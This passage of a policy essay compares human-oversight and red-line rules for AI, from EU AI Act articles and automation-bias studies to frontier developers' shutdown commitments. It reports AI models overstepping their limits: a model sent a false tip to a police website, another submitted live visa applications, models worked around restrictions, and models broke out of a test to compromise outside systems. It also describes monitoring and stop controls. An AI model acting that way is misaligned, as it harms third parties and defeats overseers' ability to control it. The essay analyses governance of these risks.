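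The term "human oversight" does not by itself require either prior approval or the ability to intervene, so drafters who want either should spell it out. For prior approval, the text should say that no decision takes effect until a specified kind of person has approved it. For intervention, it should specify what the person monitors, how quickly they can intervene and what happens to decisions already made.

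### Whether human reviewers prevent harm

Researchers have been testing human reviewers since well before the AI Act, and the early results were discouraging. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Even the participants who saw a computer's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging their own accuracy and the computer's.

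In a second experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make the decisions themselves. Seeing the score made participants react more strongly to a defendant's apparent risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. When the task was to award government loans, the score made them more cautious and reduced lending by 8.3%. So the software changed how people weighed risk against other aims, which a test of accuracy would not have revealed. The participants were not judges or loan officers, and their decisions sent no one to jail, so these results are better evidence of how such an effect can arise than of its size in a courtroom.

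Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82% to about 46%. Article 26 is therefore right to demand competence, but even very competent people misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong, which is when oversight is most needed.

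Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course in AI literacy diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those given sound advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. Doctors who had learned about AI's weaknesses still failed to filter out many of its errors, which casts doubt on a legal duty that relies on awareness. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

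A field trial gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where an even or odd case number determined whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Showing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. The trial covered one court and one fairly simple score, and researchers can never fully observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Even so, an experienced judge's decisions in real cases are closer to what Article 14 regulates than an online task is.

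Differences in relative skill help explain why the results seem to conflict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. A judge who sees the defendant in person may know things that the score leaves out, whereas an online worker with the same few facts as the software has little to add and may introduce mistakes.

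*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warns that reviewers can introduce errors of their own. In an invented example, a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects 20 of the errors and wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 30 of the software's errors and 19 of hers, for a total of 49, one fewer than without the review.

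The bank could still praise her work by accurately reporting that she corrected 40% of the errors and left 98% of the correct decisions alone.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If *p* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *w* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns, then *c* × *p* must be greater than *w* × (1 − *p*). Here *c* × *p* is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 and *w* × (1 − *p*) is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, so her review only slightly reduces the number of errors.

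Now suppose the provider improves the software so that it gets only 20 of the 1,000 applications wrong. The same reviewer, no more or less skilled than before, catches 8 of those errors but wrongly overturns about 20 correct decisions. The bank ends up with about 32 errors, compared with 20 if she had not reviewed the decisions. A provider that tested its oversight measures once and then updated the model could fail to notice that the reviewer now adds more errors than she corrects.

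Choosing which cases to review can matter more than choosing a better reviewer. Suppose that, with the original software, 100 refused applicants ask for a review and 30 of them were refused wrongly. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 12 refusals and wrongly overturns one or two correct ones. The total falls to about 39 errors, and the reviewer does a tenth of the work. This supports the GDPR's review on request, as long as people know they can ask. Review on request does nothing about applicants who wrongly received loans they cannot repay, because they are unlikely to complain.

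Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 20 errors the reviewer catches would have led to families losing their homes, and the 19 she adds are small overdrafts, her work is well worth paying for. A standard for Article 14 would need to require providers to report both the errors reviewers catch and those they add, and how serious each kind is.

### Green's case against oversight rules

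In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green used such evidence and a survey of 41 policies to argue that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that, by assuming people can, the policies let governments use algorithms that the public would otherwise reject. An agency can answer any worry about a faulty or unfair system by promising that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

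Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the same danger. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human reviewer may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the software, which stays in use.

Green's remedy was to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

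The best reply is that dropping the oversight requirement would not make flawed systems disappear, and in Dane County it would have made decisions worse. The AI Act also requires more than a human reviewer. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute human oversight for a working system. Corrêa and colleagues add that only people can bear responsibility, and that a teacher may learn that a failing student is caring for siblings at home, which no grading software would check for. They concede that reviewers often lack time or knowledge and trust the system too much, but still consider oversight a worthwhile extra safeguard.

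This reply works against anyone who wants to abolish human review, but Green proposed making agencies prove that the review works. He has the better argument there, and the word "effectively" gives regulators a way to act on it. They could require providers to test their oversight measures on the kind of people who will do the overseeing, at a realistic workload, and to repeat the test when the model changes. If regulators accept a warning in the manual instead, Article 14 will do much of what Green feared, and the systems will still carry a CE mark.

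The answers to the seven questions show what the Expert Group's idea gained and lost when it became product law.

| Question | Expert Group's guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; following them was voluntary | Providers, and deployers for staffing | Added |
| Whom does it protect? | People whose autonomy and rights AI affects | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system puts at risk | Moved from autonomy towards risk |
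| What triggers the duty? | Developing or using any AI system | Selling or using a high-risk system | Narrowed |
| What must the duty holder do? | Choose a suitable form of oversight, and test more where oversight is weak | Design for effective oversight; assign competent people; have two people confirm some biometric matches | Mostly replaced; the link between weak oversight and extra testing lost |
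| What proof must it give? | Answers to a voluntary checklist | Technical documentation, logs and a conformity assessment | Added |
| Who checks? | The organisation itself | The provider or an outside body before sale, depending on the product; market surveillance authorities afterwards | Added, though often still a self-check at first |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies | Added |

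## Human control in frontier AI developers' commitments

The stop button in Article 14 lets a bank halt a product it is using. Developers of the most capable models also worry that a model might work against the person trying to stop or change it. They therefore want to control the model itself, often before any customer can use it, rather than an attack, a decision about an applicant or a product in use.

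In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They argued that most goals give a system a reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goal once someone switches it off. OpenAI's current rules for its models use the same unusual word, so they very probably draw on this research rather than on weapons talks or product law. If those rules lack something in Article 14, that is not because OpenAI dropped a duty it had inherited.

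### Four texts on who may stop a model

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. The document's first priority is that Claude be "broadly safe", which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" during the current phase of development. Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users are in control. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic has the final say through its official decision-making processes. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse a task it considers unethical, but it may not lie, sabotage work, or resist retraining or shutdown.

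A duty not to undermine oversight does not require anyone to oversee, so a model could comply fully even if the company never monitored it. "Appropriate" is also as flexible here as in the Pentagon's directive, and Anthropic decides what it means.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. It is less clear which humans are in control. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes an earlier plan for "subordinate, controllable" systems that serve human interests, but these could be the interests of Microsoft, its customers or everyone. Microsoft had not yet used the draft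 in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027, so outsiders could not hold its current models to the draft.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the new version with the one from August. The August version already told models not to aim at evading shutdown. The new one adds a separate principle that no instruction in a conversation can override. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them. It must accept that its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. If it disagrees, it may raise its concerns through proper channels.

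OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). So a user can tell the model to stop a task, but only people with authority over the model can retrain or replace it.

The Model Spec's rules are addressed to the model, whereas the expert group on autonomous weapons insisted that duties fall on people and "not on machines". Since no regulator can fine a model, the Model Spec can in practice bind only OpenAI, which has to train its models to follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

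By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes controls that should work even if the model does not cooperate. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access and monitors all their output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

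The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the model. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, stopping the work took two and a half hours. Compared with that, saving a few seconds in the stopping mechanism matters little. The 35-second figure also covers only research, so it does not show how fast OpenAI could stop a model that millions of customers were using.

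Staff can order work to stop. The system also stops work automatically and alerts security staff if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. For larger decisions, such as whether to release a model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

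### Whether an outsider can insist

None of the four texts gives anyone outside the company a right to have a model stopped or corrected. But some of the promises can become enforceable through California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer does not follow its own published safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) covers the Act's first year.

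The document in which a company makes a promise therefore matters. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet specific legal obligations, and OpenAI (2026) lists loss of control and incident response among its subjects. The 35-second figure appeared six months later in separate company posts. California also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not invent the figure. But if OpenAI announced next year that five minutes was fast enough, it is hard to see which rule it would have broken.

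Outside experts are gaining closer access to OpenAI's systems than before. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says it has invited four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to enact safety requirements and support independent assessments, which could eventually make such access compulsory.

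### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, during Anthropic's testing and internal use, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other model actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026).

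In another case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Anthropic found that in most of the incidents, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Microsoft's draft code forbids this. The constitution is harder to test against the Philadelphia case, because Haiku 4.5 came out three months before Anthropic published the constitution. Nobody at Anthropic tried and failed to stop the model. Sending a tip takes a moment, and the power to stop a model does not help if nobody notices the action until weeks after it is over.

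This comparison considers whether an older kind of rule would have done better. None of the following rules applied to a test by an American company on an American website, so the comparison covers only what they would require in a similar case.

The GDPR would have offered almost nothing unless the tip named a real person. That person could have had the false information corrected or erased, and Anthropic would normally have had to tell the police about the correction. The right to human intervention would have added nothing, since sending a tip is not a decision with legal effects and an officer would still decide whether to investigate. An invented tip would probably not have counted as a data breach subject to the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting to the regulator.

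Product safety law comes closer to covering detection. Under the AI Act's requirements on anomalies and logs, a regulator could have asked why Anthropic did not find the tip sooner. But those requirements apply to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in an in-house test is not ordinarily one. A message in a spam folder would not trigger the Act's duty to report serious incidents either. That duty, which usually has a 15-day deadline, covers harms such as death, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights.

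The draft rules on autonomous weapons would have been the most useful for prevention. The December 2025 version included a perimeter and a cap on engagements. For a model, the equivalents would be a fixed list of websites it can reach and a limit on what it can submit. But after an incident, the state would investigate itself, and the draft contained no duty to notify whoever was affected.

None of the three would clearly have required Anthropic to tell the police within days. The European deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that checks its logs twice a year can still report every incident on time. To have helped Philadelphia, a rule would have needed to set a deadline for checking logs as well as one for reporting.

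American rules have the same gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. Under such laws, a false tip might be too minor to investigate, but it would have to be reported as a near miss.

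The White House's AI task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA then issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. The Philadelphia police would presumably be an affected party. But the practices are voluntary, and they define an incident by whether the model compromised its operator's controls, so a harmful action that compromised none of them might not count.

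### The case for control without approval

Developers have a good reason for not putting a person in the loop at every step. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would take 600,000 an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action could approve 360 an hour, so the company would need nearly 1,700 reviewers working without a break. Their approvals would mean even less than those of the bank clerk who approves 300 refusals a day.

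Control then has to come from limits set beforehand, monitoring and the power to stop. Baum and Laux regard this arrangement as real oversight, but it protects people only if the monitoring works.

But a developer can require human approval for only some actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding tool to turn on a check that flags actions that look risky and returns them to the user. In the visa case, a similar check on submissions to live government websites would have required 20 decisions, which one person could make in an afternoon. This works only if the software can tell a live site from a practice copy. Where it can't, cutting off internet access, as Anthropic did, is safer.

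### The people on the other side of the screen

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the relationship no longer includes the people affected. A loan applicant can demand human intervention under the GDPR. The four company texts cover the model's obligations to its developer and users, and the developer's promises about the model, but Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police were neither the developer nor users.

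Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should take care of third parties whom their work affects, and treat side effects as real even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI also moved its general principle on limiting side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. He regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. Firm limits on serious harm remain. For lesser harms, the user's permission now seems to be enough, although the harm may fall on someone else.

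Developers can't consult affected people before an incident if they can't identify them, but afterwards the affected party is often easy to find. In Philadelphia, it was the owner of the website. A duty to contact the affected party after an incident would restore part of what data protection law gives an individual, without requiring anyone to approve every step a model takes.

### Britain's proposed compact

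On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on AI's capability relative to people. The same day, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

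So far the proposal answers one of the seven questions, what must be done, but only in principle, and it doesn't specify what humans would control. Moyes's "meaningful human control" applied to individual attacks, while "control of AI" could mean approving an action, stopping a model or deciding whether to build one. Disclosure and independent checks suggest how compliance might be proved and checked, but Burnham has not said who would do the checking or what would follow a breach.

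Britain may also leave these questions to voluntary standards for some time. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the institute's role in the government's plans as helping to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, without seeking to mandate requirements.

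| Question | Rules for models (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) | OpenAI's controls, November 2026 | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The company, by its own choice, although the rules address the model | OpenAI, by its own choice | Presumably the countries that agree to it |
| Whom does it protect? | Users and the public, who hold no claim under the rules | The public and other organisations' systems, without a claim | People in general |
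| What triggers the duty? | Mainly an authorised person's attempt to oversee, correct or stop the model | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Undecided |
| What must the duty holder do? | Train the model to accept correction and shutdown | Contain and monitor models, and stop research output within 35 seconds of an order | Keep humans in control, by means still to be agreed |
| What proof must it give? | None that an outsider can demand under the rules | Internal safety reviews, and published test results for the most advanced models | Some disclosure of risks and incidents |
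| Who checks? | The company | OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, with assessors it invites | Independent checkers, not yet named |
| What follows a breach? | Whatever the company decides, unless it put the promise in a framework that California can enforce | An investigation, and disclosure where OpenAI considers it appropriate | Undecided |

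## Red lines from diplomacy to European Union law

Burnham called for "a line in the sand" without naming any consequence for a country that crossed it. In diplomacy, a red line is normally a warning that crossing a limit will bring a response. Arms control has no exact equivalent, and the closest is a treaty that bans a weapon outright and provides for inspections. The European Union's version, Article 5 of the AI Act, differs from both in being a list of prohibited practices, with exceptions, regulators and fines.

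### The warning to Syria and the treaty ban

On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moving around Syria or being used would be a red line for the United States. He promised "enormous consequences" but did not specify them.

This vagueness let Obama choose how to respond. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and responded by promising the rebels more support. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people (over 1,400 by the American count) in Ghouta, near Damascus. Obama prepared missile strikes. Then the British parliament voted against taking part, and he decided to ask Congress for approval, which it might well have refused.

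On 4 September he told a press conference in Stockholm, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." He was referring to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state had joined. But Syria had not, and the treaty did not authorise one government to bomb another for breaking it. The treaty's members had agreed to the ban, but it was the United States that had threatened force and could carry out the threat or drop it.

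The threat led Russia and the United States to agree on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that month. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

The convention has been in force since 1997. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. It defines these weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. Members may use chlorine to treat water, for example, but not to make a bomb. Law enforcement is a permitted use, so police may use tear gas on a crowd even though an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

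| Question | US warning to Syria, 2012 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in law; it addressed Syria's government and others fighting there | The 193 states that have joined |
| Whom does it protect? | Syrians, and American allies in the region | Everyone |
| What triggers it? | "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use | Any toxic chemical held or used for a purpose that is not permitted |
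| What must the duty holder do? | Refrain | Refrain, destroy existing weapons and make violations a crime at home |
| What proof must it give? | None | A declaration within 30 days of joining, then yearly ones |
| Who checks? | American intelligence agencies | International inspectors |
| What follows a breach? | Whatever the president decides | Suspension of rights, collective measures or referral to the UN Security Council |

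Obama's critics argue that he damaged the credibility of American threats by not carrying this one out. His defenders reply that air strikes could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Their figure is right, but the removal was incomplete. Inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. President Trump responded with missile strikes, but the treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The threat had brought Syria into the treaty, but finding and removing the chemicals required declarations and inspectors.

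### The limits the Expert Group dropped

There is no evidence that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI took the phrase "red lines" from either of these settings. The phrase is common in politics, and the group's members applied it instead to uses of AI that no benefit could justify. The group lost its own earlier wording.

Two members were assigned to draft the limits, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that does not disclose that it is AI.

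According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked early draft had a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", on uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". AI HLEG had renamed the section "Critical concerns raised by AI" by the time it published the draft for public consultation in December 2018. In a note, the group admitted that its members had not agreed on whether, or how far, the listed areas were a concern.

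The December draft was already mild. It recommended that citizens scored in one area of life get full information about the scheme and "ideally" a way to opt out. Automatic identification of people raised "strong concerns" where the law did not clearly warrant it. The group backed a binding rule only on autonomous weapons, by supporting the European Parliament's call for a common legal position.

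The final guidelines of April 2019 kept these subjects as examples of critical concerns but added a section on trade-offs between principles. In a slide presentation that March, Metzinger (2019) took this to mean that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

This is slightly too strong. Under the April guidelines, as Smuha quotes them, some rights are absolute, such as human dignity, and a system for which no acceptable trade-off exists "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged on his own slide that such situations can exist. So the guidelines kept a non-negotiable limit but did not list the uses it ruled out. An outsider can see whether a city is scoring its citizens, but a product's developer would mostly decide alone whether it offends human dignity beyond any acceptable trade-off.

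Metzinger blamed industry for the deletion. Ursula Pachl, who represented the consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, replies that it adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no interest could impose its views on the others. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did, Metzinger included. The point about dissent is fair, but the one about consensus is weaker because the same rule let the 23 company members block a text. Smuha adds that the sharpest disputes often did not divide members by stakeholder group, and some evidence supports this. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave over a passage on long-term risks, according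 to Klöver and Fanta. One of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company. Industry pressure probably explains why the term disappeared, but it probably doesn't explain every cut.

Other members thought guidelines were the wrong place for such limits. Hasselbalch, in *A human centric approach to AI*, called the outcome a success but wanted regulation with a "univocal message" on citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. Metzinger, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, expected that only the next European Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines. In June 2019 the whole group asked the EU to explore binding rules on its critical concerns. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 still contained no list of bans, and two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts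 when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

### Article 5 and the exceptions for police

The Commission's bill of April 2021 prohibited four practices:

- harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques
- harmful exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability
- social scoring by public authorities
- police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as software that checks the faces on live street cameras against a database

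The Act adopted in 2024 has eight prohibitions. It extends the ban on social scoring to companies. It also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and inferring employees' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

The limits that Metzinger and Bergmann drafted fared very differently in the AI Act. The Act bans social scoring, and it bans facial recognition with exceptions. For AI that hides what it is, the Act requires disclosure instead. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act does not cover autonomous weapons.

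The rule on live facial recognition changed at every stage.

| Version | Whose use it would ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Law enforcement | Searching for specific potential crime victims, including missing children; preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in 32 categories of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
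| Council, December 2022 | Law enforcement | The same, plus threats to health and critical infrastructure; threats no longer had to be imminent; any other offence that national law specified, if the maximum sentence was at least five years; finding people who have a sentence to serve |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Everyone | None |
| AI Act, 2024 | Law enforcement | Searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat; finding suspects in 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

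Parliament did not get a complete ban, but it narrowed the exceptions. The 32 crime categories in the 2021 bill came from the EU's rules on arrest warrants and included fraud and product piracy, so police could have scanned a shopping street for a seller of fake handbags. The list of 16 that replaced them includes murder, rape, terrorism and other grave crimes, but also environmental crime and sabotage. However, the exception for missing people widened from children to anyone.

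National law must also allow the practice, so the ban has no exceptions in a country that passes no such law. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They must report each use to two regulators, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based on the software's output alone.

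The argument for exceptions is that a kidnapped child may be walking past a camera at this moment. Digital rights groups answer that the software has to scan every face in the station to find one child, and that a city needs the cameras and the database in place all year to use the exception even once. I don't think the conditions fully answer this objection, because they govern when police may search but not whether the equipment exists.

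The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a minute before they run the search. Parliament wanted to ban searches of recorded footage too, except with a court's approval in serious cases, but the final Act treats them as high-risk and allows them under conditions. In 2025 Hungary let its police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attending one was a minor offence, not one of the 16 listed offences, so the legality of the practice under Article 5 depended largely on whether the identification was fast enough to count as real-time.

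The ban also covers only the use of live facial recognition, whereas most of Article 5's prohibitions cover sale as well. A company may therefore build and sell these systems, subject to the rules for high-risk products. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls under the GDPR rather than Article 5.

The largest gap in the Act's prohibitions comes from Article 2, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2021 bill had excluded only military systems, and the Council added national security in 2022. The Act therefore bars police from scanning a square for a shoplifter, but it does not apply to an intelligence service that scans the same square solely for national security. Governments defend the exemption by pointing to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. This is a real legal constraint, although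 the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU first extended the list in 2026. By early January, X's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Euronews (2026). On 20 January, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission was considering a ban. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act had contained nothing on the subject, but the Council and Parliament each added a ban in March, and the final amendment, which also postponed other parts of the Act, appeared in July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act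 ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Article 5 now covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system exists to generate such material, as a nudification app does, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Someone who uses a system breaks the rule only if they use it in order to make such material.

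For a general chatbot like Grok, then, the prohibition works much like a product safety standard. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, but in the amendment's recitals the European Union accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Courts will have to decide how much the recital softens the article. The softer reading has a practical justification, since users keep finding prompts that get past filters, and a rule that a single forbidden image could break might rule out every image generator. But under that reading, a provider can produce some forbidden images and still comply.

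The exceptions are narrow. Cartoonish depictions and nudity shown with consent remain lawful. For child abuse material, the ban allows police investigations and tests of whether a system complies. Without such tests, a developer could hardly check its own safeguards.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business, although criminal law may also apply. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible in the EU on 3 December. One day is too short to judge a law, but the finding does show that the ban takes no site offline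 until somebody enforces it.

### Whether Article 5 is a weaker red line

Metzinger's list would have been stricter than Article 5 in its terms, since it had no exceptions for police and included weapons. But it would have been part of voluntary guidelines, and a company that ignored it would have faced nothing worse than criticism. Article 5 is clearly the stronger red line for companies, because it binds those inside and outside the EU that sell or use AI there, and it names the authorities that can act against them.

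The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act are much weaker against governments. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its public authorities can be fined. The ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement, so in some countries a police force that breaks it may face no fine. A court could still exclude the evidence or order the scanning to stop. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has exceptions, including one for law enforcement, but its members must declare what they hold and admit foreign inspectors. Under Article 5, each country's own authorities do most of the checking.

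The list is also easier to change than the treaty. A single state's vote can block an amendment to the treaty, whereas a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can amend the AI Act. This allowed the EU to ban nudification apps within a year of the scandal. The same majorities could add an exception or remove a prohibition just as quickly.

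## Red lines in frontier AI agreements and company policies

Unlike the prohibitions in Article 5, most red lines for frontier AI come from scientists, campaigners or companies, who can set them without permission but usually can't enforce them on others.

### The Beijing consensus

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the resulting statement, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

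- be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
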